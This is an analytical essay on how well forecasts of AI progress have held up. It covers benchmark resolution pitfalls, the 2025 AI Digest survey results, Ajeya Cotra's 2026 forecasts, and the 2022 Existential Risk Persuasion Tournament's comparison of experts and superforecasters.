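Changing to a newer benchmark does not remove the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the benchmark too. NeuronFeed, a news site, reports that OpenAI has since found serious faults in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

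### One system, several scores

Two organisations can test the same system on the same benchmark and get different results. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, while the highest figure from Epoch AI's own tests was about 18.7%. The 2025 survey gave forecasters OpenAI's figure as the starting point but used Epoch AI's figures for the outcome. Someone who predicted 40% therefore expected a rise of 15 points. Measured only with Epoch AI's figures, the rise was 22 points, so a forecaster could predict the final score almost exactly and still underestimate how fast systems improved.

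One possible cause is that organisations use different subsets of the tasks. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because the rest don't work reliably on its computers, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. This seems to matter little, since leaving out the 16 problems that Epoch AI skips would change one model's score on a public ranking from 59.9% to 59.8%.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, can matter much more. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, its computing environment, and its limits on how much text a model could process. When it retested important models, their scores rose significantly. A question that relied on Epoch AI's page could have switched to "yes" that day without any new model.

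Sometimes nobody runs the test on the models that might score highest. The survey's outcome for RE-Bench, 1.13, came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but there were no results for them. METR likewise warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a measurement. The highest published result is therefore a lower limit on what the best system can do, and forecasters have to predict what testers will choose to measure as well as how AI will progress.

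### A risk category that disappeared

Another question in the survey was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 40% chance. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, and the organisers cancelled the question.

Cancelling a question, so that nobody gains or loses points, is neutral only if the reason for cancelling has nothing to do with the answer. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the rating would reach "high", and that a company would drop the category in half of those cases but never otherwise. The question then ends in "yes" 20% of the time, "no" 60% of the time and cancellation 20% of the time. Among the cases that are scored, the probability of "yes" is 25%, so a forecaster who wants a good score should answer 25% rather than 40%. This example is invented, and OpenAI may have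 had quite different reasons.

The organisers could also have settled the question as "no", because OpenAI never announced a "high" rating. A 40% forecast would then have had a Brier score of 0.16. Either rule is defensible, but forecasters need to know which one applies before they answer.

### Revisions to METR's time horizons

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a system's results on about 230 tasks:

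Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised large values of β and so made the curves too shallow (METR, 2026). Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A forecast of those horizons made in February would therefore be judged against different values in March, although the models were the same.

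Reasonable choices about which tasks to include can also change the outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all of METR's tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available ones. A forecast that it would pass ten hours would be correct only if those tasks were included.

Better results can even lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon.

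The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. According to METR's analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time.

These errors are easier to judge as months of progress. METR (2026) put the growth in time horizons at about sixfold in nine months, a doubling every three and a half months. At that rate, a 20% cut equals about one month of progress, and leaving out the public tasks equals about two and a half. The confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, or three and a half months. These errors could therefore explain why a forecast looks two months too early, but not why it looks two years too early.

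Since 8 May 2026, METR has warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours. A question about whether a system will reach 40 hours cannot be settled reliably until METR adds longer tasks. Adding them will change the measure again. When METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, it found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

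### Why early scorecards favour fast forecasts

Many AI questions have the form "Will this happen by the end of 2030?" Such a question can settle as "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it can't settle as "no" until the deadline passes. A scorecard of these questions from 2028 therefore includes only the ones that settled as "yes", which makes people who expected fast progress look more accurate than they are.

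Suppose there are ten such questions. A cautious forecaster gives each event a 50% chance, and a bold one gives each 80%. Three of the events happen by the end of 2027, and two more happen after that but before the deadline.

| Date of scorecard | Settled questions | Cautious forecaster's Brier score | Bold forecaster's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3 yes | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| End of 2030 | 5 yes, 5 no | 0.25 | 0.34 |

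The forecaster who expected fast progress seems far ahead in 2027 but finishes behind. Rewording the questions doesn't help, because a question like "Will every AI system stay below 50% on this test until the end of 2030?" can settle early only as "no", which again favours whoever expected fast progress.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by waiting until every deadline has passed or by asking forecasters for a probability for each year. If the cautious forecaster had given each event a 20% chance by the end of 2027 and the bold one had given 50%, evaluators could score all ten questions on that date, including the seven about events that hadn't happened. The cautious forecaster would do slightly better, scoring 0.22 to the bold one's 0.25. Questions about a benchmark result on a fixed date, such as those in the survey, also avoid the problem because they all settle on that date whether progress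 is fast or slow.

### Forecasts near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Forecasts about a benchmark become less informative even before it is saturated. When the survey was open, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was already about 72%, and many respondents expected it to level off at around 90%. The median forecast was 88%, and the median among Metaculus users was higher.

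With so little room left, a person who expects AI to transform the economy within three years and one who expects it to take thirty may both answer 90%. The difference between their scores then depends mostly on small things, such as the scaffold or a few faulty tests. A forecast of 95% can also be at most five points too low, but it can be much more than five points too high.

Forecasters may not know the highest possible score on a benchmark. On RE-Bench, the highest possible average over the seven problems was about 1.82, yet some people predicted more than that. Epoch AI suspects from their explanations that they had not considered the limit. On SWE-bench Verified, an audit suggested a limit of 83.6%, which turned out not to be a real limit.

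Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing tests on which current systems still score low. They can also ask about the failure rate rather than the score, because an improvement from 96% to 98% looks small but halves the number of failed tasks.

### What resolution criteria should specify

Organisers can prevent many of these disputes if they write down the following before anyone makes a forecast:

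- The version of the benchmark and the number of tasks, for example "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2), 43 problems". For a time horizon, they also need the version of the task set and the success rate.
- Whose measurement counts, and whether a developer's own figure is acceptable. The starting score that forecasters see should come from the same source.
- The conditions of the test, including the number of attempts, the tools and the spending limit. Epoch AI publishes such details for FrontierMath, where a model can use up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) per problem and has to answer once it reaches 660,000. For a separate test on unsolved mathematical problems, Epoch AI allows one attempt, $300 and 72 hours per problem.
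- The date on which the organisers will read the result, and whether corrections after that date count.
- What happens if the tasks change, the method changes or nobody publishes a figure. The organisers might use the last result before the change, have someone rerun the old version, or cancel the question.

Strict criteria can tie a question to a test that is later found to be faulty. Organisers could let a judge substitute a better test, but forecasters would then have to predict the judge's decision too. A simpler option is to settle the original question on the original version of the test and ask a new question about the corrected one. This works only if the old version remains available. Epoch AI, for example, still links to version 1 of FrontierMath.

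## How accurate were one-year forecasts of AI progress?

In the winter of 2024–25, Binksmith and colleagues asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They ran the survey for AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, together with the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI has since compared the 421 respondents' forecasts with the actual outcomes.

### Who the forecasters were

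The respondents selected themselves. A few well-known AI researchers shared their own forecasts, which may have brought in some of their followers, but few respondents had more than five years of experience in AI.

They also expected AI to advance quickly. Asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would become 50% likely, half of the respondents named 2030 or earlier, and 90% named 2040 or earlier. The organisers defined HLMI as AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters of respondents saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI notes that such views are fairly common among people concerned with AI safety. The results therefore don't show how well AI researchers in general, or the public, would have done.

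Every question was optional, and between 317 and 380 people answered each of the seven numerical ones. The last column of the table shows how often their 80% ranges contained the outcome.

| Question | Value when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% reported for o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
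| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% (first recorded as 66.3%) | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% reported for o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

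### Benchmark scores

Epoch AI concluded that the median forecasts were mostly right about benchmarks, which was a little generous, especially after the correction to OSWorld. The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, but the other three missed by about 7, 13 and 20 points. The forecasters still got the general scale of progress right, and they erred in both directions, overestimating scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimating them on Cybench and OSWorld.

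The forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. In late December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score far above the previous best of 2%. That score was already higher than the median forecast made before the announcement. Epoch AI puts that early median about 30 points below the final result and the median after the announcement about 10 points above it. About a third of the forecasters answered before the announcement and two-thirds after, and the two groups' errors happened to cancel out.

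Epoch AI's reviewer had also expected more than 50% on FrontierMath, and now thinks even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so forecasters might have expected a system that could handle graduate mathematics to solve most of them. But the levels did not reliably predict which problems AI systems could solve, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

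A few dozen people gave written reasons for their forecasts. Those who expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified argued that programming suits models trained to reason step by step, that companies work hard to raise their scores on it, and that scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI's reviewer agrees with all three arguments and finds it slightly puzzling that the score did not get closer to 90%. The arguments were good reasons to expect a rise, but they were not enough to predict how large it would be.

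The optimists thought OSWorld mainly posed engineering problems that companies could solve with enough time and effort. The pessimists thought the tasks required a system to understand images of the screen, which was difficult for language models. Epoch AI thinks the pessimists overstated this obstacle, because a system can do much of OSWorld without using the visual interface.

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extrapolate from past scores. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. But companies did publish them, and the 82% comes from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic ran.

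The survey's starting value for Cybench was also out of date. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. If respondents had expected the same 27-point rise from the correct starting value, their median forecast would have been 72%, which would have halved the error.

### Revenue and public concern

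Respondents also started from an outdated revenue figure, and they expected only about half of what the three companies reached. The question asked about annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion included a number for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together.

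Most of the error came from underestimating revenue growth, and the survey's outdated starting figure explains the rest. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times that starting figure. The same growth from the actual starting value of $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which closes roughly 40% of the gap between the median forecast and actual revenue of $30.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates a smaller effect because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

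Another possible reason is that people confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, which is lower when revenue is rising. Epoch AI found little sign of this in the 33 written explanations. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two to the full year, and the other 22 were too vague to tell. Anyone who multiplied the survey's starting figure by an expected growth rate would also have avoided the mistake without noticing the distinction.

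Public concern about technology rose much less than respondents expected. The organisers measured it using Gallup's monthly poll on the most important problem facing the United States. The median forecast was for the share naming computers or technology to more than quadruple to 2%, the same share that crime and education each had in April 2025. A forecast of no change would have been much closer. The few people who forecast more than 5% often expected job losses or worries about AI safety to capture public attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a round number.

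Epoch AI connects these results to podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The benchmark results fit the first half, but revenue is evidence against the second, because it grew faster than even this optimistic group expected.

### OpenAI's risk levels

The survey also included four yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels that it assigned to its models.

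| Risk area | Change in question | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Cancelled | None |

The average score on the three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. Most of the error comes from the weapons question. OpenAI's "high" level required a model either to help an expert develop a new kind of threat or to give meaningful help to someone with only basic training in a relevant field. Many respondents argued that models would not produce new kinds of threats, and Epoch AI agrees that they haven't. Respondents also doubted that models could give enough help to people with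 basic training, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met that condition.

OpenAI replaced its risk categories in April 2025, and in May the organisers expected to settle the weapons question as ambiguous, but Epoch AI later listed it as a "yes". Without this question, the average Brier score would have been 0.14, so the organisers' decision determined whether the median forecasts did better or worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

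### Were the ranges wide enough?

For each question that asked for a number, 35% to 39% of respondents added a usable 80% range. About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. But all the ranges for a given question depend on the same outcome, so there were effectively only seven tests. The share containing the outcome varied from 87.0% on SWE-bench Verified to 57.7% on revenue. The OSWorld figure may predate the correction to that benchmark's result.

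Readers of Nicholas Carlini's website gave ranges that were far too narrow when he asked them for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 (Carlini, 2025, *AI forecasting retrospective*). One question was what share of the participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. Readers could have answered "0 to 100%", but most gave narrow ranges, and these were so spread out that no single value lay inside more than half of them. Carlini therefore knew years before the outcome that at least half of the readers would be wrong. He found the same overconfidence on all the questions.

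The AI Digest respondents may have done better because they were forecasting only a year ahead and saw recent scores before they answered. Ranges were also optional, so the respondents who gave them may have been more careful than the rest.

### Can benchmark accuracy show who is right about AGI?

In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland noted that the survey's forecasters had been about right on benchmarks and that their median year for human-level AI (HLMI) was 2030. He wrote that this would "naively" suggest the world was roughly on track for HLMI in 2030.

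Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it by 2030. They averaged 0.059 on the benchmark questions, compared with −0.014 for those who expected it by 2030, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). If the groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time.

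This makes the benchmark results weak evidence about when HLMI will arrive. Suppose a reader thinks 2030 and 2040 are equally likely dates. If people who expected 2030 and people who expected 2040 predicted the year's scores about equally well, the reader has no reason to move far from even odds. People who expected HLMI sooner tended to forecast higher scores, but one year of progress on five related benchmarks was not enough to show which group's forecasts were better.

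The survey also could not test the widest disagreement over when HLMI will arrive, because very few respondents thought it was many decades away. About four-fifths of those who expected HLMI after 2030 expected it by 2040.

### How individual forecasters did

The AI Futures Project also reported how its own staff ranked among the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. He and Larsen got their worst scores on RE-Bench, and Vollmer got his on SWE-bench Verified, because all three expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland kept his place anonymous because he was in charge of settling the questions and had chosen the scoring method.

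Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who has since joined METR, came third. She submitted her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also forecast revenue of only $17 billion. Forecasters could therefore rank high despite large errors, and her revenue forecast probably didn't lower her rank much because most others also underestimated revenue.

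The 2026 survey closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, and its organisers can't score it in full until the year ends. In January, Cotra published her own forecasts for the end of 2026, with ranges for most.

| Quantity | Value in January 2026 | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon reported by METR | 4 hours 49 minutes | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours |
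| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks | 154 | Not given | 169 | Not given |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the most important problem | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists, in percentage points | +4.4 | −10 | +4 | +8 |

Her forecast for the index is almost pure extrapolation from its previous rise of 15.5 points a year. Her revenue forecast is less consistent with her explanation. She called it a roughly fivefold increase, like the one she thought had occurred in 2025, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. Fivefold growth would give about $150 billion.

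By March she had decided that her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 was too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she explained that the trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a little under 20 hours, and that she had raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up recently. METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, only two and a half months after the previous record holder.

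Cotra warned against taking the estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to another result: the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, far above her original 80th percentile. METR may not be able to check either number, because its current tasks are too short to measure such long horizons reliably.

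In January Cotra had also listed ten tasks. She gave AI systems about an 80% chance of being able to do each of the five easier ones by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. She assessed them in another Planned Obsolescence (2026) post in August, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
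|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a card game | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film from one paragraph | Not yet, but on track | Make a film of over 10 minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
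| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game that lasts ten hours | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

AI exceeded Cotra's expectations most in mathematics. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with proofs or counterexamples that software had checked. Cotra said that her forecast about a journal paper had therefore failed, but several people replied that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. She decided that the forecast was "beaten in spirit", because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics.

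The birthday party was hard to judge for a different reason. AI systems seemed able to do each part of the job, but she found no documented case of one organising a whole party. An AI system might be able to do it with more setup and expense than anyone wants for a child's party.

Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The number of completed tasks doesn't clearly support this. By mid-August, about 60% of the time between her forecasts and the deadline had passed. If each event was equally likely to happen at any point in the year, her probabilities implied about three successes by then. She counted two clear successes, one probable one and one ambiguous one. If AI systems improve throughout the year, more of the successes should come towards the end, which makes her impression easier to defend. She pointed out that she had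 picked easily specified tasks, which tend to be easier for AI systems.

Her January list ended with much more extreme events. She gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She put the chance of humans irrecoverably losing control of AI at 0.5%. If AI research is not automated by the deadline, her 10% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01, while a forecast of 1% would get 0.0001. Both are excellent scores, so one year without automation would be little evidence of which probability was better.

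### Public predictions without probabilities

Predictions that people volunteered in public seem to have been less accurate than the survey's medians. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor assessed a dozen predictions about 2025, including one of her own. She judged one correct, one partly correct, and ten false or probably false. In nine of those ten cases, AI achieved less than predicted. For example, one person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, but the best system reached 37.2%. Taylor warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect fast progress, so her collection doesn't show that forecasters in general were too optimistic.

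Marking predictions "true" or "false" also loses information. One prediction that Taylor marked false gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would, in 2025, solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Its Brier score of 0.36 is poor, but much better than the 1 it would have received if it had been made with 100% confidence. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) uses letter grades to allow for predictions that came true late. It gives a D− rather than an F to the prediction that AI would regularly fool a non-expert judge in a ten-minute conversation because, in the writer's view, AI had reached that point by 2025, a few years later than he had predicted.

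The yearly State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record. Its editors publish predictions and grade them in the following year's edition, giving a reason for each verdict. Of their 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, they counted 31 as hits, 8 as partial hits and 20 as misses. Of their ten predictions from 2025, they counted 2 as hits, 5 as partial hits and 3 as misses. The editors advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits, since they grade their own predictions. They also argue that the 53% hit rate of the earlier predictions shouldn't be compared to a coin flip, because most of them were about unlikely events. That is plausible, but how good the hit rate is depends on how unlikely the events were. It would be very good if each had a 20% chance, and bad if each had a 90% chance.

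## Did AI experts or superforecasters predict benchmark results better in the 2022 tournament?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, included both AI experts and superforecasters. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), from the tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the first accuracy results. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to four milestones that AI has since reached, although both groups underestimated AI progress. Across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate.

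### How the tournament worked

The XPT's 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and the danger each poses to humanity. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about long-term risks.

Accounts of the tournament disagree about the size of the two groups. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Bridget Williams, in another joint post, and the institute, in its announcement of the accuracy results, both give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The second count must be right, because Hadshar's table includes forecasts from 88 superforecasters on the risk of an AI catastrophe.

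Only some of the 80 experts specialised in AI. Thirty AI experts answered the question about catastrophe, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, another post in the series, calls the sample of AI experts small. They may not have been experts in building AI systems. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, who "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". McCluskey thought the organisers had picked experts who had some respectable publication on one of the risks. But he came across only a small fraction of the participants, so he could have missed any machine learning researchers who took part.

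The tournament had four stages, in which participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams. Each team also summarised its main arguments for and against. According to McCluskey, the organisers asked participants to focus on at least 15 assigned questions out of 59. The institute gives a total of 172, probably because it counts each deadline (such as 2030, 2050 or 2100) as a separate question.

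The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for good explanations. They couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and were scored on how well they predicted the forecasts of other experts and superforecasters. This gives people a reason to think hard about a distant question, but it rewards them for knowing the other participants' opinions, which may be wrong.

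Participants could change their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, in four months of discussion, neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views on the largest risks.

### Four AI results

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

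| Test | Result in question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | Best AI score by June 2025 | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) | Best AI score by June 2025 | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | Best AI score by June 2025 | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal standard, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
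| Average | | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each benchmark percentage seems to be the probability that participants gave to a score at least as high as the one AI systems achieved. The institute describes the results as higher than participants anticipated, and the probability of any exact score would be close to zero. For the Olympiad, participants forecast the year in which AI would win a gold medal, so the percentage is the probability that it would win one as early as it did.

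On this reading, three of the results were higher than both groups' median forecasts, and the Olympiad result came earlier than both medians. The experts were only slightly too cautious about QUALITY, where they gave almost an even chance to a score at least as high as the actual one. The superforecasters were much further off. If their percentages came from a single forecaster, three of the four results would have fallen outside that person's 80% ranges.

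The probabilities can also be scored by treating each result as a yes-or-no question. The table below is only an illustration because it applies the scoring formulas to each group's overall probability, while the institute scored individual participants.

| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Mean log score (higher is better) | −1.55 | −2.60 |

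Both groups did worse than the 0.25 and −0.69 that someone would get by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. That comparison is too harsh, however, because nobody in 2022 knew which scores to ask about. The thresholds come from the results themselves. A well-calibrated forecaster's probability for "at least as high as what happened" is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Calling that probability u, her expected scores are:

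Brier: ∫₀¹ (1 − u)² du = 1/3

Log: ∫₀¹ ln(u) du = −1

The experts' scores are moderately worse than these, and the superforecasters' are far worse.

Setting the threshold at the result also always favours whoever forecast higher. Someone who was certain that AI would score 100% on every benchmark would get a perfect Brier score of 0, whatever happened. The experts' lead is still meaningful, because their medians, too, were below the results. But it could come from wider uncertainty as well as from higher expectations. The institute's 2023 report, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, found "little or no separation" between the groups' forecasts for the same three benchmarks in 2030. An evaluator would need the full distributions and a scoring rule such as the CRPS to tell the two explanations apart.

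Like other questions that can settle early, the Olympiad question could do so only in favour of people who expected fast progress. The benchmark questions settled on a fixed date. The experts still lead without the Olympiad question, with a mean Brier score of 0.50 against 0.77 for the superforecasters.

### All 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the groups on every question that had settled, counting experts only on questions within their own field. The scores of the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles if scores follow a bell curve. The difference was not statistically significant. With only 38 questions, this doesn't prove that the groups are equally good, but there is little sign that either has a general advantage.

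Both groups were much more accurate than the public. Williams writes that the institute gave some of the questions to college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. The graduates scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly at the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants didn't do better than two simple rules, though, one that predicted no change and one that extrapolated trends. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly, so a rule that ignores the news was usually right. The no-change rule can hardly have done well on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose further than most participants expected, so its good overall average doesn't make it a safe way to forecast AI.

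The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is more than five times the gap between experts and superforecasters. On this range of subjects, asking many people would therefore improve a forecast more than choosing between the two groups. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

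A median can cancel out errors only if forecasters err in different directions. On the four AI results, most people in both groups erred in the same direction, so combining their forecasts could not have removed the error.

### Why the experts' lead in AI disappears overall

The four questions on AI results have little effect on an average over all 38. In the illustration above, the experts' mean Brier score on those four is better by about 0.24. If the groups had tied on the other 34, the experts' lead over the whole set would be only 0.025. To match the experts overall, the superforecasters would need to be better by 0.03 on each of those 34.

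The many questions about unlikely events also make the groups look more alike, because forecasts of 4% and 1% get almost the same Brier score when the event doesn't happen.

On climate technology, the superforecasters' medians were closer to the results.

| Quantity in 2024 | Domain experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
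| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

In both AI and climate technology, experts expected more technological change than superforecasters did. This made their forecasts better in AI, where change was faster than expected, and worse in climate technology, where it was slower. The AI experts may therefore have done better because they were more optimistic about their own field in a period when optimism happened to be right. But the AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people, and two climate questions are too few to show that experts are generally too optimistic about their own fields. The AI experts may also have had good reasons for expecting faster progress.

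The four AI results can't settle this question because they are closely linked. Large language models took all four tests, two of which are in mathematics, and better training methods or higher spending can raise every score together. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but by mid-2023 a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, according to Astral Codex Ten. Anyone who underestimated how much companies would spend was likely to underestimate several benchmark scores too.

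A well-calibrated forecaster would sometimes give low probabilities to four results in a row by bad luck. The table shows how often her average probability would be as low as each group's, with and without such a link.

| | Average as low as the experts' 24.6% | Average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent results | About 1 time in 25 | About 1 time in 1,000 |
| Four results that all depend on one advance | About 1 time in 4 | About 1 time in 10 |

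If the four results were independent, it would be very hard to attribute the superforecasters' error to bad luck. If one advance produced all four, they amount to a single forecast that the experts got less wrong. The results were probably partly independent, since skill at reading long texts and at mathematics don't always improve together. They are good evidence that the experts had a more accurate picture of language models in 2022, but much weaker evidence that AI experts generally forecast AI better. To test that, researchers would need results from other periods, including one in which progress was slower than expected. Later panels have begun to provide some results from other periods.

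### Does short-run accuracy show whose views on risk to trust?

Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the dangers of AI than about benchmarks. Hadshar gives each group's median forecasts for 2100. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in population below 5,000.

| Caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
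|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The more accurate short-run forecasters did not agree with one another about these risks. If they had, others could have given their views more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared the groups' median estimates of several long-term risks. It also calculated the correlation between accuracy and each risk estimate. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A person's score on the 38 questions is therefore almost no help in predicting whether they expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

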